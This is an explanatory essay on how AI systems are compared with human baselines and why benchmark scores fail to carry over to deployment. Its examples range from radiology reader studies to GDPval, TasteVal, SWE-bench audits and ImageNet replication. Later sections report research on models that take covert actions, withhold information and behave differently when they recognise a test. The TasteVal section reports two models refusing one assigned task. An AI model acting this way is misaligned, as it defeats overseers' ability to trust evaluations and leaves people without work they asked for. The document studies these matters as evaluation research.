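The calculations for showing that a system is no worse than people relied on a known human error rate. In practice, evaluators have to measure that rate. Figures from other studies seldom help because the people in them judged different cases, which may have included more early-stage tumours. Evaluators therefore usually give the same cases to the machine and a defined group of people, and score all the answers in the same way.

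### Matching the conditions

The machine and the people should get the same instructions, and whoever scores the answers should not know which ones came from the machine. It is harder to decide how much information and time each should get. A physician who sees only the scan lacks information she would have at work, such as the patient's history, so a comparison on scans alone measures who reads scans better. To learn who makes better decisions, the tester has to give each the information and time they would have in actual use.

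Research on predicting crime shows that the details of such a comparison can change its result. Dressel and Farid gave each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. When researchers repeated the experiment, they got nearly the same result. But the participants were told after every answer whether they were right, which judges are not. When the researchers withheld this feedback, the algorithms did clearly better than the participants. Neither version tested judges, who have more experience than the participants and see the defendant in person.

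Developers of large general-purpose models often claim "superhuman" performance based on a human baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made a checklist of recommendations for designing, running and reporting such baselines and applied it to 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to establish how machines and people differ. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list the main pitfalls from that review: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

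These faults can easily produce a false claim. Suppose people answer 50 questions drawn from a benchmark of 500 and get 84% right, while a model answers all 500 and gets 90%. The human figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model's lead may be due to chance.

Readers can judge a comparison between a model and people only if the developer publishes the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited, how the testers got them to perform, what they scored and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

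### Reader studies

The most settled form of this design is medical imaging's multi-reader multi-case study, in which clinicians, called readers, interpret images. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* sets out the uncontroversial parts. The images come from the kind of patients the test is meant for, and the readers resemble the clinicians who would use it in practice. The readers don't know which patients are ill or how common the disease is in the set. Each reader sees the images in random order, and readings of the same patient by the same reader are often at least a month apart to reduce the effect of memory. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes how an independent panel of experts can supply the correct answers, provided its members are kept separate from the readers.

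Such a study samples both patients and readers, and either sample can be unlucky. A standard model, given in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, makes this explicit. If reader j uses method i, the measured performance is

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the general level, τᵢ is the effect of method i, Rⱼ is the skill of reader j, and (τR)ᵢⱼ is the extra benefit or harm reader j gets from method i. The error εᵢⱼ comes mostly from the particular cases. All readers see the same cases, so their errors are correlated. For example, a set with many faint tumours lowers every reader's score.

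A simpler version shows what this does to the human average. With r readers and n cases, its variance is roughly

σ²_R/r + σ²_C/n + σ²_E/(rn),

where σ²_R measures how much readers differ in skill, σ²_C how much cases differ in difficulty, and σ²_E everything else. Suppose readers find 80% of cancers on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between readers, and σ²_C is 0.06. This leaves about 0.094 for σ²_E. The standard error of the human average is then:

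| | 50 cancers | 5,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 readers | 5.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 60 readers | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |

With six readers, a hundredfold increase in cases removes only about a third of the error, because the six may still be unusually good or bad. Treating the 300 readings in the first cell as independent would give a standard error of 2.3 points, less than half the true value. The reader term disappears if the claim is only about those six people, but a hospital that employs other radiologists needs to know about radiologists in general.

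*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 published studies, found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. Two-thirds selected cases using criteria beyond the disease in question, such as difficulty, and only about half of those explained how. Difficult cases may be suitable for comparing two methods, but not for estimating the usual human error rate.

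A recent heart study shows the full design for testing a system that advises. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* tested software that lays a coloured map over emergency CT scans to help doctors spot damaged heart muscle. Two junior residents, two experienced residents and two experts read the scans, split into two groups with one reader from each level. The first group read 60 cases with the map and 59 without it, and the second group did the reverse. At least two weeks later they swapped, so every reader read all 119 cases both ways, making 1,428 readings in total. The map improved detection. Comparing each reader's results with and without the map largely cancels out differences in general skill, but six readers are too few to show how much the benefit varies among doctors.

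To test a machine that decides alone, researchers compare its answers with people's on the same cases. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020) compared a Google system with six American radiologists on about 500 mammograms. The measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a reader ranks a random patient with cancer as more suspicious than a random patient without it. The system scored higher than all six radiologists and exceeded their average by 11.5 percentage points. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them less careful than they are at work.

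### When experts disagree

The panel that supplies the correct answers is also human, and experts often disagree. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, which tests models on finance and law questions, reports that two human experts agreed on 79.6% of judgements about whether an answer met a criterion.

Suppose two equally good experts agree on 80% of yes-or-no cases and err independently. If each is right with probability a, then

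a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8,

which gives a ≈ 0.89. If the tester takes one expert's answers as correct, a perfect machine scores 89% and the other expert scores 80%. A machine that had learned to copy the first expert's mistakes could score higher than the perfect one. Experts who trained together probably share some mistakes, in which case they are right less often than their agreement suggests.

A tester can use the majority view of a larger panel as the reference standard, or drop the cases on which the panel is split. Dropping them makes the standard clearer but removes the cases where judgement matters most. Both the machine and the people then look better than they are, and the tester doesn't learn which of them handles hard cases better.

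Some questions may have no correct answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social support. On average, the participants agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. On one task, which asked whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose these tasks because they are subjective, so the figures do not apply to mammograms. For such tasks, they recommend comparing the spread of a machine's answers with the spread of people's, since a machine that matched every label would disagree with most people on many items.

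### When human decisions hide the outcome

Sometimes human decisions determine whether anyone sees the correct answer. This is called the selective labels problem. After an arrest, for example, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether the defendants who were sent home came back for trial, but nobody finds out what the jailed defendants would have done. The clinic that biopsied only the people its physicians had flagged had a version of this problem.

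If an algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, it cannot be scored on that case, because no one knows how that person would have behaved if released. Estimating that behaviour from released defendants with similar records is risky, because the judge may have seen something the records lack. For example, a defendant whose family came to the hearing may be safer to release than one with the same record whose family stayed away.

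Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly overcame this problem with records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They trained a model to use the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age to predict who would miss a court date, the risk that New York law required judges to consider. They then used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, even though chance largely determines which judge gets which case.

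In a simplified example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court. Strict judges release 80, of whom 15 miss court. The researcher starts with the lenient judges' 90 and uses the algorithm to choose the ten riskiest to jail. If 12 of the remaining 80 missed court, the algorithm has done better than the strict judges at the same release rate. The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because those of all 90 are on record. The algorithm also did better in this kind of comparison on the real data. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

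This method covers only the additional people the algorithm would jail, so it cannot show whether the algorithm would be right to release people whom even lenient judges jailed. To calculate the effect on the whole city, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. By that estimate, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates.

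These gains are large, and the comparison between lenient and strict judges makes it hard to attribute all of them to hidden information. However, they come from a simulation on past cases, and the study measures judges on a single outcome. A judge who released a parent with a high risk of missing court may have been thinking of the children, but the study's measure counts that decision as a mistake.

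### Average people, experts and the best of several

In the screening example, the physicians found 80% of the sick people. Suppose that this was the average of five physicians, who found 64%, 74%, 82%, 88% and 92%. System A, at 90%, does better than the average and better than four of the five physicians, but worse than the best one. A developer could truthfully report any of these three comparisons in a press release.

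The best physician's 92% probably overstates that physician's true sensitivity. If five physicians with a true sensitivity of 80% each read 50 cancers and erred independently, the highest of their scores would average about 87% by luck alone. To compare the machine with the best physician, testers should choose that physician using other cases, just as developers choose a model on validation data and measure its performance on test data.

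A panel of physicians is harder to match than most individual physicians. Three physicians with 80% sensitivity who missed cancers independently and decided by majority would find about 90%, the same as System A. Real physicians tend to miss the same faint tumours, so a real panel would gain less. The right comparison depends on what the machine will replace. A hospital where two radiologists read every scan needs to compare the machine with the pair, while a clinic with one generalist needs to compare it with that generalist.

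Two groups proposed in 2026 to measure machines against the whole population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes giving the same tasks under the same conditions to a machine and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning, the result would be the share of people the machine outperforms.

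Romero and colleagues want a scale for all of humanity, which nobody can test directly. They take test questions with known human success rates, for example from the PISA studies of schoolchildren. They then give a language model the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test, and ask it to estimate what share p of the world's population would succeed. The question's difficulty is

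L = −log_B(p),

so if the base B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2. A machine that can handle level 2 in one ability and level 4 in another is then stronger in the latter in a sense that does not depend on the benchmark. The researchers checked the estimates by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and report low errors for the best version. That check covers people who took the tests. It says little about the many adults who have never taken one, and for them the scale depends on what a language model believes about them.

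A system's position on such a scale helps track progress, but it is not enough to decide whether to deploy the system. A machine could read mammograms better than 99% of adults but still worse than every radiologist. Burnell and colleagues themselves insist that testing general abilities is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

### GDPval: office work judged by professionals

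OpenAI built GDPval to compare general-purpose models with professionals on realistic work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on computers. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, which took about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then read the request and ranked unlabelled human and machine versions.

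On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The model is slightly further from parity than this figure suggests, because ties count in its favour. If two equally good professionals tied on 10% of tasks, each would score 55% by this measure.

Each model produced three versions of every task, and three graders judged each version, which makes 1,980 comparisons. If the nine verdicts on a task were independent, the margin of error would be about 2 points. If they always agreed, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be nearly 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. The figures for single occupations are very uncertain because each occupation has only five tasks.

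The grading was only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. With a prompt to check its formatting, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points. A lawyer therefore can't tell from a single win rate how much of a model's shortfall comes from legal errors and how much from formatting.

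Other professionals rated how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it lost to people. About half of it was acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of the ratings the new grader preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% was bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so by this count less than 2% of all its work was catastrophic. Whether people do better is unknown, because nobody rated the human work in the same way.

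Scores have since risen steeply. According to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*, GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. On these tasks, the best models now usually equal or beat the work of an experienced professional.

However, the tasks leave out an important part of the job. The request contains everything the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants and where the figures are. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length. No professionals worked from the shortened requests, so the experiment does not show whether the gap between GPT-5 and people widened.

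GDPx, a newer test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, requires models to find the facts themselves, in one case by searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly all models scored zero in finance and law. These results are a strong reason not to read 84.9% as readiness to replace an employee. But they don't show that models do worse than people, which would require a human score under the same eight-hour limit.

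### TasteVal: directing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses tasks with measurable results, so it needs no graders. It tests the judgement needed to direct machine-learning experiments, such as choosing which text to train a language model on. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the results. Every participant uses the same agent, which is not told whether it is working for a person or a machine. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor and 120 hours in all.

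The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and paid each to study the field beforehand. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task. If the best expert needed 40 processor hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. The researchers also compare final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution counts as 0 and the best expert's solution as 1.

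| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |

Only Opus 5.5's interval lies wholly above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies greatly between them. Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as the best expert, but its final results were only 14% better, so the size of its lead depends on whether efficiency or final results matter to the user.

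The comparison favours the humans because it sets the best expert on each task against a model's average over six attempts. Each task had three experts on average, and the best of three would typically outrank about three-quarters of such experts. Human performance varied widely, so the models' lead over the average expert would be larger. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

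Other features of the test favour the models. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would, so the test compares machines with a kind of researcher who is becoming rare. The experts also had to get used to giving orders to a software agent. A monitor rejected between five and six of their requests per attempt, mostly for being too vague, compared with about one request in every two attempts by Opus 5.5. Rejected requests used none of the processor time, however. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks. The researchers who ran the test left that task out of the two models' scores, whereas an employer would count it as work not done.

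The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research rarely has. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how well the model would compare with people who also lacked it.

### Whether the errors fall on the same cases

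Two readers with known error rates can still differ in whom they fail. Among the 50 sick people in the screening example, System A misses 5 and the physicians miss 10. The overlap can range from complete to none:

| Missed by both | Missed by System A alone | Found by at least one | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 4 | 50 − 1 = 49 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 50 − 0 = 50 | −0.15 |

The last column corrects for chance. If the errors were independent, both readers would be right on 72% of cases and both wrong on 2%, so they would be right or wrong together on 74%. If c is the share of cases on which this actually happens, then

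κ = (c − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74).

In the first row, replacing the physicians with System A harms no sick person, since the physicians would have missed the same five people. In the last row, the machine finds five more sick people in total than the physicians do, but it misses five whom they would have found. Like the pedestrian whom a careful driver would have avoided, those five can complain that a person would have spared them the harm. If the machine advises the physicians instead of replacing them, the last row is the most promising, because the machine and the physicians together find every sick person, provided that the physicians can tell when to believe the machine.

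Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" performance, measured by the number of right answers, from "human-like" performance, which includes the pattern of errors. The evidence suggests that machines can reach human-level performance without being human-like. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and image-recognition networks picture by picture. Networks tended to fail on the same pictures as other networks, and people on the same pictures as other people, but the errors of networks and people overlapped little more than expected by chance. Networks trained on far more data have since come closer to the human pattern. In the mammogram study, the system found a cancer that all six radiologists had missed, and missed one that all six had found.

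Some overlap in errors is still likely where people and machines find the same things hard. Romero and colleagues cite experiments with simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, in which language models failed more often as the problems scored higher on a measure of difficulty that also predicts human failure. But people and machines can make different mistakes even when they find the same things hard. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 matched or beat the experts on average, but it rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for improvement.

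## Experiments on why test scores fail to carry over to use

A machine can match physicians on a fair set of shared cases and still do worse once a hospital installs it. Experiments have isolated four reasons: the data may change, training may leave part of the model's behaviour to chance, test questions may leak or contain mistakes, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The usual remedy, a better sample, helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

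### Copying a test set

Image classifiers improved for years on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the scores would carry over to a new test set, which they made as similar to the old one as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for choosing those that showed the right object. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on 10,000 new photographs.

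Every model did worse on the new set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that scored best on the old set fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new one. With 10,000 photographs, the margin of error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain the drop.

An obvious suspect was overuse of the old test set, since researchers had tuned their models against it for almost ten years. Write S and S′ for the old and new test sets, D and D′ for the populations they came from, and L for a model's error rate. Then

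L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The brackets give, in order, the effect of tuning, the difference between the populations, and chance. If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most years of tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less than the older ones. Accuracy on the new set roughly followed the line

new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 points,

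so a model with 80% on the old set scored about 69% on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Tuning might still have cost every model the same amount, which this comparison cannot detect.

The difference between the populations is therefore the most likely cause. To see how this difference could arise, the researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying only how many of the workers had to agree that a photograph showed the object.

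| How the photographs were chosen | Average share of workers who agreed | Change in accuracy from the old set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the agreement on the old set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, but average accuracy varied by 14 points between them. Nearly all the neural networks in the study were within 14 points of each other.

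Part of the main drop has since turned out to be a measurement problem. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so some photographs reached the required level of agreement by luck and the new set was harder than it seemed. Their correction left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained. Even so, the researchers who built the new set had followed the original procedure closely and ended up with a different population.

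Newer models lose much less accuracy under such changes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet itself. On the rebuilt test set, CLIP still lost six points, scoring 70.1%, while the older network scored 64.3%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. Broad training data probably helps because fewer test pictures are then unlike anything in it.

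### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a specific reason why test scores failed to carry over for chest X-rays, whereas in the ImageNet experiment nobody could say exactly what had changed between the two sets. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

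Researchers trained one model on combined images from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then measured its area under the curve, which is how often the model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without.

| Test images | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did better on the pooled images than on those of either hospital alone because, in the pooled set, a model can do well just by recognising where an image comes from. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images from the NIH. A rule that used no information about the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would correctly order roughly 74% of pairs containing one pneumonia image and one other image. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital,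 and chance would get half of those right. The total is about 86%, and the researchers measured 0.861 for such a rule.

A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient made this easy, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Much of the pooled score of 0.931 therefore reflected differences between hospitals, and the model was no better at detecting pneumonia within either training hospital than in Indiana.

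To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varying the rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the combined score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia.

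The problem also occurs within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network made no errors distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, partly because the departments used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that models for diagnosing COVID-19 relied on features such as text markers on the image and did worse at new hospitals.

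When a model is used on data that differ from its test data, a better test sample can largely correct the error in its score. Indiana's hospitals could have learned how well the model worked there by testing it on a random sample of their own X-rays, but not by testing it on more images from New York. The new estimate holds only until a hospital buys new scanners or its patients change, and correcting the estimate does not improve the model.

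### Equal scores and different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so changed data cannot fully explain the failures. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The developer gets one of these models, and which one can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

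Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at the daily rate

β − 1/D.

Suppose this rate is 0.2. An illness with β = 0.3 that lasts ten days then fits the data as well as one with β = 0.7 that lasts two days. At the peak, 30% of the population would be infected with the ten-day illness, but under 5% with the two-day illness. More case counts from the first weeks could not show which forecast is right, since both illnesses produce the same counts in that period.

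A larger test set of the same kind cannot separate two underspecified models for a similar reason. If models f and g have the same expected error on the test population P, the measured difference between them approaches

R_P(f) − R_P(g) = 0

as the number of cases grows. The test says nothing about how they differ on another population, such as pictures from a new camera.

Including a few unusual cases in the test population helps very little. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 shows fog, and that f gets 10% of the foggy pictures wrong while g gets 40% wrong. If they are equally good otherwise, their overall error rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points. If one is right and the other wrong on 5% of all pictures, the formula for paired comparisons with physicians gives

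n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.0003² ≈ 4.4 million pictures.

If their errors in fog are independent, about 40 foggy pictures would be enough.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random numbers. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on 300 million pictures, varying only the random start of its final training stage. They tested all the copies on ordinary, corrupted and unusual pictures. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

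| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| How often two copies disagreed on ImageNet | 16% | 6% |
| How often two copies disagreed on ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied many times more on some corrupted ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones, and copies that handled one kind of corruption well did not reliably handle another. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on difficult pictures, so larger models and more data help, but its copies still differed in accuracy.

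The same thing happened with medical images. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetic patients and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies varied more on these images than on the standard test. Two copies with almost the same calibration on the four familiar cameras gave clearly different probabilities on the new one. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, the copies differed on one skin type in a way that chance did not easily explain, though the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

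In a language experiment, researchers tested 100 versions of the model BERT on identifying whom a pronoun referred to. The versions' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. The sentences contained enough information to answer without associating professions with men or women, but the researchers also measured how closely each version's use of such associations matched American employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Anyone choosing between the versions by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

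More test cases of the same kind do not fix underspecification, but cases from the new conditions can fix it for those conditions. A developer with pictures from the new camera can pick a copy that handles them well, and that copy need not be less accurate on ordinary cases. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to include. A developer who trains a new copy on the same data would also have to repeat these tests, even if the ordinary score is unchanged.

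### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The test questions and answers discussed so far were sound, but two recent audits of programming benchmarks found many that were not. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and writes a correction. Tests hidden from the model then check the correction. Three software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

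OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new check of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention. One test, for example, accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the described task.

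OpenAI chose to recheck problems that its model found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that nobody rechecked may include more. A programmer who solved every other problem but none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure real improvement.

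These faults lower scores, but contamination raises them, because the original corrections are public and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original correction or exact details of the description. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the size of the effect is unknown. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not name, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced that setting.

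The two errors can partly cancel, so nobody can tell from the score alone how much of it comes from skill. A model that can solve 75% of the sound problems scores 63% if it fails all 82 faulty ones, but 71% if it remembers what half of the faulty ones require.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers assigned to each, the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and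 has withdrawn its recommendation.

If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes are on broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores.

Taking more problems from the same public projects fixes neither contamination nor faulty tests. New, unpublished problems can avoid contamination, at least until they become public. OpenAI cites GDPval, its test of office work, as an example of privately written tasks. Faulty tests are errors in the reference standard, so no sampling method removes them. Careful checking reduces their number, but three reviewers per problem were too few for SWE-bench Verified.

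### Models that recognise a test

A language model's answer can depend on anything in the text it receives, including signs that it is being tested. Knowing about a test can also affect people's decisions, as with the radiologists who read mammograms knowing that no patient's care depended on their readings.

This breaks the inference from test to use even if the tasks are a perfect sample. Let a be the share of test cases in which the model believes it is being tested, and b the share of real cases in which it wrongly believes so. Suppose it misbehaves at rate m₁ when it has this belief and at rate m₀ otherwise. The rate in use then exceeds the rate in the test by

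(a − b)(m₀ − m₁).

A model might misbehave in 1% of cases that it does not classify as tests and in 0.1% of cases that it does. If it classifies every test case correctly and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, its misbehaviour rate will be 0.1% in the test but about 0.96% in use. A larger test would only measure the 0.1% more precisely. The test would not understate the rate in use if the model classified test cases as tests no more often than real cases, or if the classification did not affect its behaviour.

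In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on the effect of models' awareness that they may be being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the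 researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that the awareness accounted for part of the improvement. In a later post on models' awareness of their situation, OpenAI states that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify conversations, labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of cases from traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. With these figures, a − b is about 0.95, so nearly all of the difference between m₀ and m₁ would be missing from the test result.

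The comparison is not entirely fair, because coding benchmarks differ from ordinary chats in subject as well as origin. A model that can identify a test when asked may also not do so unprompted, and even if it does, it may behave no differently. The figures do show that GPT-5.2 could tell these cases apart, so a good result on them is hard to trust.

### Testing on samples of real usage

In the same research, OpenAI tried to make test results carry over to use by testing new models on real conversations. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the replies that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares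 the rates.

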